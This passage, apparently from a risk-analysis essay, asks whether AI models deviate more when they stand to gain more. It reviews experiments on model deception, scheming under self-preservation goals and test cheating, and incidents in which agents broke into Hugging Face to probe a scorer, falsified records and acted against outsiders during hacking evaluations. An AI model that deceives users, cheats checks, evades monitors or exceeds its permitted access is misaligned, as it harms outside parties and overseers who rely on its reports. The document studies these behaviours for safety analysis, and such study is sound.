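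At q = 0.75, marshals are the better choice by 74 to 46, and they remain better whenever q is above about 0.31. The government therefore doesn't need to know the probability of an attack precisely, and marshals would still be better if all the terrorists were of the second kind.

What a terrorist does depends partly on whether he expects marshals, and so on what he thinks the government expects of him. Each side can keep reasoning about the other's expectations without end. Rios and Rios Insua stop where the defender has no more information, assume that all values are equally likely at that point, and check whether replacing this assumption changes the recommendation. If it does, the defender needs better intelligence. Experts still have to guess, but about questions they can more plausibly answer, such as how much a group values success, and the method shows which guesses affect the recommendation.

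The method still assumes that attackers choose the attack that serves them best. Rios and Rios Insua criticise an earlier model in which the probability of each attack was proportional to its value to the attacker. If one attack is worth 60 to him and another 40, the earlier model has him choose the worse one 40% of the time. In Rios and Rios Insua's model, he chooses it only in simulations where the defender may have misjudged him.

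A defender with such a model can also exploit the attacker's mistaken beliefs. In another example, she has half her guards at each of two sites, and an attack fails with a probability equal to the share of guards at that site. The attacker can't see the guards, but she thinks he overestimates how many are at the first site. Her best move is to transfer 15% of all her guards to the second site in full view. He probably still believes the second site is weaker, so there is a 94% chance he attacks it, and her chance of stopping him rises from 50% to about 63%. If she moved many more, he would begin to suspect that the first site was nearly empty.

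### From terrorists to AI components

Analysts know that a terrorist is hostile and need to work out where and when he will strike. With an AI component, they also don't know whether it has an aim that conflicts with its task. Defending against the worst case is therefore harder to justify than it was for Brown and Cox. Splitting the protection added 60,000 expected deaths if the terrorist couldn't do research, and treating a harmless component as an enemy also has drawbacks, such as slower work and less money for dealing with ordinary faults.

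If the component does have such an aim, it can easily do the research a terrorist must do to find out whether attack B will work, because it is already inside the system. A monitoring model reads every command before deciding whether to allow it, and an agent with broad permissions on a company's servers may be able to read the settings of the program that checks its commands. For a component like that, the column in which the attacker can check his plans is probably the right place to start.

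Whether the defences should be spread out depends on how much the component can choose. An agent that plans its own steps can avoid a well-guarded database and target a badly guarded one, much as the terrorist moved from B to A. A monitoring model may respond to stricter checks on one type of command by shifting its misses to another type, but it can only let through commands that someone else has sent.

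The defenders' best argument, that nobody has the inputs, is much weaker for AI. No one can put a terrorist group through the same decision 10,000 times and change only what it stands to gain. Developers can do this with a model, so they could measure some of the quantities that Rios and Rios Insua had to guess. They also control most of the information the model receives, so they have more opportunity to exploit its beliefs than the defender with two sites had. But self-defeating estimates are a more serious problem for AI. A terrorist would have to steal the experts' ranking before he could act on it, whereas a model takes part in its own test, and if it detects the test, it can behave in whatever way it predicts will produce a result that serves its goals.

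Developers can also retrain or replace a component, which no government can do with a terrorist group. Each such change, like each new safeguard, may alter when the component deviates, so a rate measured before the change may be as poor a guide as the record of attacks in which the elite had mostly chosen A. Ezell and colleagues' rule was to estimate again after every change in the defences, which is far easier to do for a model that can be retested the next day.

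## Do AI models deviate more when they stand to gain more?

Several research groups have given AI models the same task twice, once with something to gain from deviating and once without. Most of the models deviated more often when there was something to gain. This is a weak form of selectivity, and it doesn't show that deviations will be concentrated where the stakes are high.

Whether a night watchman leaves a door unlocked might depend on three things that are easy to confuse. It might depend on whether he gains anything, so that he does it only when someone pays him. It might depend on how much he gains, so that he does it more readily for $50,000 than for $20,000. Or it might depend on the harm, so that he takes a bribe to unlock a warehouse of garden furniture but refuses the same bribe for a warehouse of vaccines. He could be sensitive to any one of these without the others.

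Experiments have shown that many models respond to whether they would gain by deviating. Results conflict on how the size of the gain affects them, and hardly anyone has tested how they respond to harm.

### A game in which a lie can pay

In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) had 18 models play a two-player game for points. The model privately picks option A or B, then sends the other player a message in its own words, and the other player picks. The model scores if the picks match, and the other player scores if they differ. So a model that has picked A gains by claiming to have picked B, provided the other player believes it. The instructions did not ask for deception. Taylor and Bergen preregistered their hypotheses and ran each version of the game 144 times per model.

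They changed one feature of the game at a time and looked for models that then misstated their choice significantly less often:

| Change to the game | Models that misstated their choice less often |
|---|---|
| All payoffs are zero | 11 of 18 |
| Both players do best by cooperating | 4 of 18 |
| The other player picks before the message arrives | 11 of 18 |
| The instructions add that lying is morally wrong | 8 of 18 |

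The change in turn order is the cleanest test, because it leaves the payoffs alone and only makes the message useless.

The cooperative game fits the selectivity argument less well. Both players do best if both pick A, but B gives a player 10 points whatever the other does. Across all the models, a model announced A and picked B in 244 trials, and announced B and picked A in only 66. Taylor and Bergen suggest that the models were protecting themselves, but B's 10 points were already safe, so the false message gained them nothing. They also suggest that the models may have handled the numbers badly, since the payoffs closely resemble those in the competitive game.

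Each model was tested in several comparisons, so some results could be significant by chance. After correcting for this, Taylor and Bergen count only four models as still showing an effect of the payoffs: Claude 3 Opus, Gemma 3 12B, Magistral Small and Qwen3 30B Thinking. The same four passed the comparison with the cooperative game. In the comparison with zero payoffs, each of the eleven results had less than a one in 1,000 probability of arising by chance, small enough to survive a correction for two tests. The corrected count therefore apparently includes only models that passed both comparisons, and it understates the evidence that eleven models respond to having something to win.

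Models that did better on two reasoning tests also tended to be more sensitive to these changes. Taylor and Bergen report four of the six correlations as significant, with values between 0.53 and 0.59, but they had only 17 models because one was no longer available. In two pairs of related models, the model trained to reason at length misstated its choice more often in the competitive game. The reasoning models may also have had more training overall, so reasoning itself may not be the cause.

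Many of the 18 models are old, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and the Claude 3 family, all released in 2024 or earlier. A bluff in a game is also a doubtful example of a deviation, since the model's task was to score points and bluffing is a normal way to do that. The result also depends on how explicit the instructions are. When Taylor and Bergen told one model, Llama 3 70B, more explicitly what the other player knew, it misstated its choice less often in the competitive game.

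### Customer service with a reason to lie

Newer experiments use tasks in which lying is clearly not part of the job. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduces KnownLieBench, which tests 18 models, most of them from 2026, as customer-service agents. In a typical case, a customer is entitled to a refund to their card, but the company would rather keep the money. The model first answers a neutral question about what the customer is owed, and the test counts only the cases where the model answers correctly. A later false statement is therefore much less likely to be an honest mistake.

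The model then talks to a simulated customer. In one version it has no reason to mislead the customer. In another it has a private business objective that favours denying the claim, with no mention of lying. In the last version its instructions tell it to deny the claim and give a false explanation. These are the shares of conversations in which five of the models lied, averaged over customers with different levels of trust:

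| Model | No incentive | Business incentive | Told to lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5% | 12.5% | 87% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.5% | 37.5% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.1% | 53% | 86% |

With the incentive, the 18 models lied in about 24% of conversations on average. Lying was very rare without it, so the incentive clearly caused most of these lies, though some models hardly responded to it. The average also combines different kinds of lies. In about a third of the conversations with lies under the business incentive, the agent at some point told the customer about the remedy they were owed, and the lie may have been an invented fee or deadline. Leaving out these conversations lowers the average from 22% to 15% for the 15 models whose records survive.

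The experiment also varied how likely a lie was to work. Trusting customers accepted plausible explanations, while suspicious ones looked up the policy. Among the 11 models that lied most, about 18% of lies succeeded with suspicious customers and 58% with trusting ones, but the models lied to both about 38% of the time. The watchman, by contrast, would accept a smaller bribe if he had a better chance of success. However, the models could probably judge a customer's trust only from the conversation, so they may not have known when a lie was more likely to work.

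In this experiment, the company gains, not the model. A model that lies for the company may just be following its employer's wishes too far. The customer is lied to either way, but if so, an analyst who wants to predict the next lie should look at what the company wants instead of looking for a hidden aim in the model.

### Pressure, rewards and weak checks

*DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,532 pairs of office and programming tasks. The two tasks in a pair share the same facts, files and tools, but one adds a reason to deceive: a reward, a threat of replacement, a conflicting demand, or a sign that nobody will check the work closely. Deception includes claiming to have downloaded a file after receiving an error message that the file didn't exist.

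The added reason increased deception in every model and in all three kinds of task. On average, deception rose by 42 percentage points when models had to report the results of using tools, by 28 points in programming, and by 56 points in long tasks with many steps. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, deceived in 1.5% of long tasks without the added reason and in 48% with it.

These averages combine changes that affect different parts of the watchman's decision rule. A reward raises the gain from deviating, while weak checking raises the chance of success. A threat of replacement makes honest failure worse for the model. The simple rule leaves out this effect because it assumes that behaving as intended has no downside. So the averages show that the models respond to their circumstances, but not that a larger gain alone would produce the same increase.

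How often a model deceived without an added reason was a poor guide to how often it deceived with one. In the long tasks, Grok 4.5 deceived 3% of the time in the neutral version and 99.6% of the time with the added reason. Claude Opus 5's rate rose from 58% to 83%. A company that chose the model with the lower neutral rate would have picked the one that deceived more when given a reason.

The rates also depend heavily on the test. Under a business incentive, Claude Sonnet 5 lied in about 1.6% of the customer-service conversations. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, it deceived in 36% to 79% of tasks when it had an added reason to deceive, depending on the kind of task, and in 53% of the long tasks even without one. Different definitions probably explain part of the gap. KnownLieBench counts a lie only if the judge, another AI model, can quote a false claim, whereas Xu and colleagues also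 count hiding an earlier failure. They also used an AI judge, which agreed with volunteers on 97% of a sample of 100 tasks, so its labels seem reliable for that broader definition.

### What happens when the model has an aim

The argument for selectivity requires a component with an aim that conflicts with its task. In *SchemeArena*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested how much difference such an aim makes. They built 400 scenarios in which an AI agent has an ordinary task and tools for doing it. They could add a long-term goal, such as keeping itself in operation, and pressure, such as a warning that failure would lead to its replacement. A judge model decided whether each run counted as scheming.

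With neither a conflicting long-term goal nor pressure, the agents schemed in 22% to 32% of runs. Pressure alone raised the rate by 2.0 to 8.5 percentage points. The long-term goal alone raised it to 81% in Qwen3-8B, 79% in Qwen3-32B, 76% in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 74% in OpenAI's o1. Worse consequences for failure therefore had little effect on agents without a conflicting goal, which is roughly what the selectivity argument predicts.

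The goal came from the instructions, though, so the experiment shows what agents do when they have a conflicting goal, not how often they have one. A watchman whose employer tells him his long-term goal is to get rich might reasonably think the employer wants him to take bribes. Ruan and colleagues think agents with stronger goals of their own might need much weaker prompting, but their experiment doesn't test this.

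The baseline of 22% to 32% isn't a natural rate of scheming either. Ruan and colleagues first ran several models on each candidate scenario, with a goal and a hint encouraging them to pursue it, and kept the scenario only if at least one model schemed. Filtering this way makes sense for a stress test, but it removes the scenarios in which every model behaved well.

The judge may also label too many runs as scheming. Ruan and colleagues compared its labels with human labels on a sample of runs and report 83.03% accuracy, 83.03% precision and 100% recall. Perfect recall means that the judge flagged every run that the human annotators labelled as scheming. Precision is the share of flagged runs that the annotators also labelled as scheming. If the judge had correctly left even one run unflagged, its accuracy would have been higher than its precision. The two are equal, so it must have flagged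 every run in the sample, including the 17% that the annotators didn't consider scheming. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the judge can recognise runs without scheming, which makes the baseline especially doubtful. The large difference between runs with and without a goal is harder to attribute to the judge's errors, because the same judge labelled both.

### Unclear instructions or a wish for reward?

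Models may also deviate because they misunderstand which instruction matters most. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes programming agents that were told to follow a specification but also told that their work would be accepted when all tests passed. One test contradicted the specification, so an agent could not honestly do both. Five models cheated in 88% of the relevant runs. When the experimenters added one sentence saying which instruction had priority, no model cheated in 280 runs, and in 279 of them the agent left the test failing and reported the conflict.

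This result suggests that the agents interpreted unclear instructions in a way that favoured passing the tests, rather than being determined to pass by any means. But the added sentence may also have changed what the agents expected the evaluators to accept. If so, it removed the benefit of cheating as well as the ambiguity, and either change could explain the result.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) comes closer to testing an aim that a model acquired in training. The experimenters made some copies of a model believe that the grader rewarded finishing the task while the company's leadership demanded honesty, and made other copies believe the reverse. A copy that follows the grader should lie more in the first case. The experimenters tested an earlier and a later version of a model from the training of OpenAI's o3. The earlier version behaved much the same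 with either belief. The later version's willingness to lie depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded, both in a programming task and in one where it could falsify regulatory reports.

The later version therefore seems to respond to whether lying earns reward, even when the company's leadership wants something else. But this evidence comes from only one line of models, and a model that pursues reward won't necessarily deviate more where people could get hurt.

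### Multiplying the payoffs

*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) compared payoffs of different sizes in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. The payoffs are penalties, and each player is told to keep its own total low. If both cooperate, each gets 2. If both betray, each gets 6. If only one betrays, that player gets 0 and the other gets 10.

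Han and colleagues multiplied all four penalties by the same number, using ten values from 0.01 to 1,000. In standard game theory, this doesn't change which choice is best. A selective component could still respond to the change if it also has a fixed reluctance to betray. The watchman refused a $10,000 bribe because his expected gain of $9,000 was less than his expected penalty of $5,000 plus $5,000 worth of guilt. If the bribe and the penalty are both ten times larger but his guilt is the same, he compares $90,000 with $55,000 and accepts. Without guilt, he would accept both offers. So if models have a fixed reluctance to betray, they should betray more often as the numbers grow.

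The five models played 10,000 games of ten rounds each, always against a copy of themselves. Their rates of cooperation did change with the size of the penalties, but not in the same way:

| Model | Lowest cooperation rate | Highest cooperation rate | Change as penalties grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% | Falls, then recovers |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% | Rises, then levels off |
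| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% | Stays fairly high |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% | Falls slightly |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% | Rises steeply |

Grok changed the most, and it did the opposite of what a fixed reluctance would predict. In most models, the largest changes came at the low end of the scale, where the penalties are fractions, and there was no consistent pattern between ordinary and very large penalties. An earlier experiment with three older models had similarly mixed results. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) found that as the payoffs shrank, GPT-4o became more selfish, Mistral Large became less selfish, and Claude 3.5 Haiku showed no clear trend.

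Some of this may be confusion about the numbers. Han and colleagues told each player either that it was cooperative or that it was selfish. When the penalties were smallest, all five models cooperated more if they had been called selfish, and Qwen and Grok did so at every penalty size. Han and colleagues don't claim to know why. One possibility is that the models sometimes treated the penalties as rewards. A selfish player that made this mistake would always cooperate, because cooperating brings a penalty of 10 instead of 6 against a defector and 2 instead of 0 against a cooperator. Huynh and colleagues suspected the same mistake when Claude 3.5 Haiku played in Vietnamese with small penalties.

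These experiments therefore show that models react to the size of the numbers, but not that they deviate more as the payoff grows. Betrayal also isn't a clear deviation here, since each player had been told to minimise its own penalty. The experimenters scaled the losses along with the gains, so the results don't show what would happen if only the gain from betrayal grew.

In the scheming experiments, adding pressure only slightly raised the rate of scheming among agents that already had a long-term goal. If the pressure made the goal more worth pursuing, this is a little evidence that the agents were only weakly sensitive to the size of the payoff. But more than 70% of these runs already counted as scheming, which left less room for an increase, and nobody measured how much more the goal was worth under pressure.

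A better experiment would offer a model increasing gains from the same deviation while keeping everything else the same. Taylor and Bergen propose a similar experiment, a series of games whose payoffs change in small steps from cooperative to competitive. Deviation could rise slowly with the gain, as lying did with the prize in the dice games, or it could start at a specific level of gain, as when the watchman changes his mind at a certain price.

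### When someone else bears the cost

The experiment that comes closest to measuring sensitivity to harm studies broken promises. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had nine models play six games in groups of three to five players. Each player publicly announces a move and then privately chooses one. In one game, the players fish in a shared lake, and the stock collapses if they take too much in total. A model that has announced a catch of two can secretly take five.

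On average, the models broke their promises in 56.6% of situations. In games with only two possible moves, they took more than 70% of the opportunities to gain by breaking a promise. Most broken promises served the model's own interest, but the models differed widely in whether they also hurt the group.

This shows again that models respond to whether they gain by deviating. It is weaker evidence about harm, because the games offer different opportunities. In two games, every broken promise that benefits the player hurts the group, while in two others none does. Only the fishing game offers every combination of gain or loss for the player and for the group. So if a model breaks more promises in a game where this is harmless, the reason may be the game's rules rather than concern for the other players. Shi and colleagues also classify harm by whether the group gains or loses, which doesn't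 show whether a model would hesitate more before causing a large loss to the group than a small one.

The experimenters also assigned the promises, so the models had not chosen to make them and may have treated them more as suggested first moves than as promises. Most models did not acknowledge in their written reasoning that they were breaking a promise. Shi and colleagues think this looks more like unreflective pursuit of points than deliberate deception. The distinction may not matter much for an event tree, since a deviation can depend on the payoff without any reasoning about deception.

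The office and customer-service tests cover fields with very different stakes, but they don't settle the question either. Xu and colleagues found that models under inducement deceived more in medical, legal and financial tasks than in programming tasks with automatic checks. Higher stakes could explain this, since harm to a patient is usually worse than a bug in a program, but the lack of automatic checks could explain it just as well. In KnownLieBench, different models lied most in different fields, even though wrongly denying a vehicle recall could be far more dangerous than wrongly denying a shop refund.

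An experimenter could separate these explanations by changing only what the customer would lose, from a $20 refund to a repair for faulty brakes, while keeping the company's gain and the checks the same. If a model lied less often as the harm grew, its internal resistance to lying would be rising with the harm, as it seemed to for the people who returned fuller wallets. If it lied equally often, greater harm would neither deter deviations nor encourage them.

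Even a model that ignores how much harm it could do and how much it stands to gain can produce the correlation, if dangerous tasks are the ones where it gains something by deviating. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was about 25 times as likely to lie with the business incentive as without it. The company with a million tasks a year and 100 deviations would have an expected loss of about 350 units a year instead of 110 if its AI system responded that strongly and the incentive were present in all 100 high-stakes tasks and no others. If the incentive were equally common among high-stakes and low-stakes tasks, the expected loss would stay at 110, however strongly the system responded to it.

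## Do recent incidents and error patterns look selective?

A component that deviates whenever the payoff is above a threshold should do so every time it faces the same high-payoff task. So researchers can look for selectivity by giving a model the same task many times and checking whether it goes wrong in the same way. They can also look at what AI agents were trying to gain when they caused trouble outside a laboratory. The repeated tests mostly show erratic errors, but the incidents of 2026 look much more purposeful.

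### Errors that repeat and errors that don't

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split a model's error on a task into two parts. Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average:

error = bias² + variance.

They call the share of total error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

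Suppose two watchmen each leave a door unlocked one night in ten. The first is forgetful and has a 10% chance of leaving it unlocked on any night. The second always unlocks it on the one night when thieves pay him, and never on the other nine. Score an unlocked door as 1 and a locked door as 0, and imagine repeating each of the ten nights many times. If the chance of an unlocked door on a particular night is d, the average score for that night is also d. The correct score is 0, so the squared bias is d² and the variance is d(1 − d). Adding up the ten nights gives:

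| Watchman | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetful | 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 | 10 × 0.09 = 0.9 | 1 | 90% |
| Bribed | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0% |

The two watchmen have the same average failure rate, but the measure separates them completely. This doesn't prove that the second one has an aim. A watchman who misunderstands one lock, and so always leaves that door open, would also have an incoherence of 0%.

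### Long tasks and large models

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two small reasoning models from OpenAI, and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025. They usually ran each model at least 30 times on each task. The tasks included science questions, repairs to real software, and questions about how an AI should behave, such as whether it would object to being disconnected. For the software repairs, they used the same arithmetic as in the watchman example, with a failed test of the model's code in place of an unlocked door.

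The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became. Harder questions usually take longer reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also compared different attempts at the same question. Attempts longer than the median were about as accurate as shorter ones, but their errors were considerably more incoherent. On one question about disconnection, Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time, which is hard to reconcile with a settled wish to stay switched on.

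In the Qwen3 family, larger models were more consistent in their errors on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, although that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which means they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently.

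Averaging several attempts reduces variance but not bias. When Hägele and colleagues averaged one model's answers over groups of up to 32 attempts, the variance fell in proportion to the size of the group. A company can therefore reduce erratic errors by asking a model the same question several times and averaging its answers, but averaging can't undo an action an agent has already taken, such as deleting a database.

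Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If they are right, an analyst can treat AI failures as random faults without much error.

### Why erratic errors don't rule out selectivity

The conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the models had nothing to gain from a wrong answer on most of these tasks. Their errors on such tasks are poor evidence of how they behave when they do have something to gain.

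Error-incoherence is also a poor way to detect the selectivity that matters to a risk estimate. For the company with a million tasks a year, an AI system that was 1,000 times as likely to deviate on a high-stakes task as on a low-stakes one raised the expected loss from 110 units to 9,200. But its error-incoherence would still be about 99%, compared with 99.99% if its deviations were random. It would deviate on only 9% of the high-stakes tasks, so anyone who repeated one of those tasks would mostly see it behave well and would probably attribute the occasional failure to chance.

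Hägele and colleagues say their result could reverse if developers reward the wrong thing. They divide bias into how far the model departs from what its training rewarded and how far the training departs from what its developers wanted. They believe the second part was negligible in their tasks, but they worry that with a faulty reward it would come to dominate as more capable models make fewer errors of other kinds. A model that has learned to chase a faulty score would then do so consistently.

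### Searching for hidden aims

Developers also look directly for aims that a model might be hiding. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published with the model in July, reports "no new concerning alignment properties". Anthropic had already judged the alignment risk from Claude Fable 5, a more capable model, to be very low. Anthropic was assessing its own models, but an aim that a model pursued at every chance would be hard to miss in such tests.

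*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* describes a more pointed test. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, had four models act as coding assistants inside an AI company and watched for sabotage of safety research. A model that wanted to escape human control would have had a good reason to sabotage that work, but the researchers confirmed no case of it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to help with the research, but they did so openly, where a developer can count the refusals.

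### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings.

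OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a hacking benchmark. Each had to break into a test program through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret string as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

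The agents stood to gain a passing score by cheating. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible to solve as intended, and the agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had one of these tasks. They couldn't pass honestly, so they had the most to gain from cheating. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the secret strings. But they had read the paper describing the benchmark, and they expected the scorer to check their records and fail any agent that had obtained its string the wrong way. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

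OpenAI was not running any such check. The agents could have passed by submitting their strings, so they attacked another company for a score they could already have had. An analyst using the real scoring rules to work out what an attack would gain would have seen no reason for one. The watchman decides based on what he believes about his chances, and the agents seem to have done the same.

METR had GPT-5.6 Sol label the written reasoning of the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or other agents' records, 66 wanted passwords or shared equipment, and 21 wanted to help other agents. An agent could have several motives. METR did not have time to check the labels closely, and GPT-5.6 Sol was labelling an attack in which other copies of it had taken part. Many agents had no clear idea how Hugging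 Face would help them and hoped to find something useful.

A few agents weighed gains against losses much as the watchman does. One had prepared a script to tamper with its own scoring. It estimated that the script would help in fewer than 5% of cases and might ruin its submission in more than 20%, so it removed the script minutes before submitting. Others risked ending their own runs to gather information for the group. The group recruited many of these volunteers from agents near the end of their budgets, and some already expected to fail, so they had little to lose.

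The attack also looks consistent. Of 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours when it began, more than 90% joined. If these had been independent repeats of one situation, with a 90% chance of joining each time, the error-incoherence would have been 10%. But the agents were reading each other's messages and some were following orders, so their decisions weren't independent. A researcher also told METR that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases. Some of them may therefore have joined because others had, regardless of what they stood to gain.

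Harm to Hugging Face seems to have been incidental. One leading agent hoped that the company's systems might be connected to the test programs, and it appeared to lose interest when it found no connection, although its run ended soon afterwards. Another could have deleted or restarted the company's machines but left them alone because of the "huge ethical risks". When one agent suggested emailing a stranger for access to a dataset, another vetoed the idea. The agents' attempts at concealment also suggest that harm wasn't the aim. At least 20% of the agents were interested in falsifying their own records, but in the cases METR saw, they wanted to fool the scorer, and they seldom reasoned about hiding from people.

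But such scruples rarely stopped the agents. They often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task, and one explained its decision with the words "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found only between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. In terms of the decision rule, the agents gave some weight to avoiding harm to outsiders, but usually too little to change their decision.

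### Nineteen actions in 122 runs

Later in the same month, agents in one of AISI's own routine hacking evaluations took sustained action against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Willison (2026) quotes the institute's technical paper, which covers 122 attempts at two challenges between 25 and 28 July. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of these attempts, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The actions failed, and AISI knows of no resulting harm.

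The payoff was again success at the task, which OpenAI says was to break into three connected simulated networks and retrieve a final string. AISI had given the agents internet access, partly so they could download tools, and had switched off some of the models' safeguards to see what they were capable of. The payoff was much the same in all the runs, so we can't tell from them whether a larger one would have produced more deviations.

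The 19 actions occurred in 10 of the 122 runs. If they had been distributed at random, they would have occurred in about 18. Once an agent had gone outside the test, it was apparently more likely to do so again. Some agents could have been pursuing a plan, but some runs may also have lasted longer or gone worse than others.

Some of the agents may also have misunderstood what they were allowed to do. OpenAI says the instructions named the networks to attack and several systems to leave alone. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that AISI had not explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do on the internet. But Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes AISI as seeing signs of "novel, potentially deceptive behaviours". An agent that thought it had permission would have less reason to deceive anyone, unless it regarded deception as part of playing a hacker.

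### A model with a better average

AISI then built a simulation of the summer's incidents to test GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, reports that Astra wrote malicious code for an open-source project outside the test's scope and invented identities to deceive the project's developers. AISI found that Astra took malicious actions up to 12% of the time when it was unclear whether internet access was within the test's scope.

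OpenAI's figures for ordinary work are more reassuring. When OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI also reports that Astra is significantly less likely to take destructive actions, such as unauthorised transactions, in realistic browsing and office settings.

A model can be safer on average and still be more dangerous where an attack is possible. Suppose that Sol misbehaves on 1% of ordinary tasks and Astra on 0.5%, and that one task in 1,000 resembles AISI's simulation. On those rare tasks, suppose Sol carries out an attack 2% of the time and Astra 12%. Sol's overall rate would be about 1.0% and Astra's about 0.51%. A company comparing these averages would conclude that Astra was nearly twice as safe, although Astra would be six times as likely to carry out an attack when it had the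 chance.

Selectivity would produce a pattern like this, but a difference in ability could too. If both models attempted an attack on 20% of the rare tasks, and Astra succeeded in 60% of its attempts and Sol in 10%, they would complete attacks on the same 12% and 2% of those tasks. Astra would then be no more likely than Sol to attempt an attack, though it would still be more dangerous.

Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher who worked on the Hugging Face investigation, is suspicious of the improvements. Transformer quotes him as saying that a fall in particular kinds of misbehaviour from a high rate to almost zero suggests that developers have papered over specific problems without removing the drives behind them. If so, a lower average rate would be a poor guide to how models behave in situations that developers had not thought to train on. OpenAI acknowledges that its results are limited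 because models may recognise that they are being tested.

### Selecting for score or for harm

The agents in these incidents seem to have selected for score, deviating where it might help them pass. An agent that selected for harm would deviate where it could do the most damage. Often the two would behave differently:

| Situation | Agent that wants the score | Agent that wants to do harm |
|---|---|---|
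| Honest work would pass, and an outside system is open to attack | Does the work | Attacks |
| Honest work would fail, but the answer is in the agent's own files | Takes the answer | Attacks |
| Honest work would fail, and only an outside system might help | Attacks | Attacks |

The Hugging Face agents believed they were in the last situation, where the attack alone can't show which kind of agent carried it out. What they did once inside therefore matters, and the restraint and loss of interest that METR describes fit a desire for a high score much better than a desire to do harm. The second situation is also evidence for this, because most of the agents would probably have submitted the strings they already held and left Hugging Face alone if they had known the scorer would accept them.

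Goal-directed failures coincide with high-consequence opportunities when a task is too hard to complete honestly and what would help belongs to someone else. Other people's passwords, private data and computers are useful for many tasks, and losing control of them would hurt their owners most. The failures and opportunities also coincide when an agent's score depends on taking something from others. An agent that a company rewards for trading profits might gain most from the manipulation that costs other investors most. By contrast, a model that edits the tests for its own program usually hurts only the people who rely on that program.

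So an event tree's borrowed failure rate can be wrong even without a malicious agent. Suppose the AI system in the million-task company cheats only on the 100 tasks a year that it can't do honestly. If these are spread at random among its tasks, the expected loss is 110 units. If ten of them are among the 100 high-loss tasks, the loss is 10,090 units, though the system is equally indifferent to harm in both cases. An analyst could therefore learn a lot by finding out which of the dangerous tasks the system probably can't do honestly.

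### What incident reports leave out

None of this gives a reliable measure of selectivity. Of AISI's 122 runs, 10 (8%) were affected, but with so few runs the underlying rate could plausibly be from about 4.5% to 14%, even if every run was independent. Mythos 5 took 17 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, but these counts don't show which model is more prone to such behaviour, because that depends on how many runs each one had.

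A more serious gap is that we don't know how many opportunities agents passed over. Twenty incidents on impossible tasks and five on ordinary ones wouldn't show selectivity if agents had attempted 8,000 impossible tasks and 2,000 ordinary ones, because the rate would be 0.25% for both. METR's records cover agents that had joined the exchange of messages, so we can't use them to compare those agents with the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched. If there were 20,000 agents and 30% had impossible tasks, 6,000 agents had a reason to cheat, and at least 4,800 of them never joined. Some may have chosen not to cheat, while others may have run out of budget or never come across the messages.

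Public reports also over-represent incidents that hurt outsiders, because outsiders notice them. Suppose an agent deviates 100 times, and ten of these deviations harm another company. If all ten become public but only one in ten of the harmless ones does, the public will hear of 19 incidents, more than half of them harmful. Deviation will seem to correlate with high stakes even if the agent never took the stakes into account. The bias can reverse when nobody detects the harm, as with a subtle flaw in a piece of safety research.

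Investigators depend on developers for access, too. OpenAI chose the dates the Hugging Face investigation covered, and agreed with METR on the questions it would answer. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise. METR stands by its findings, but admits that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some of its decisions about the report.

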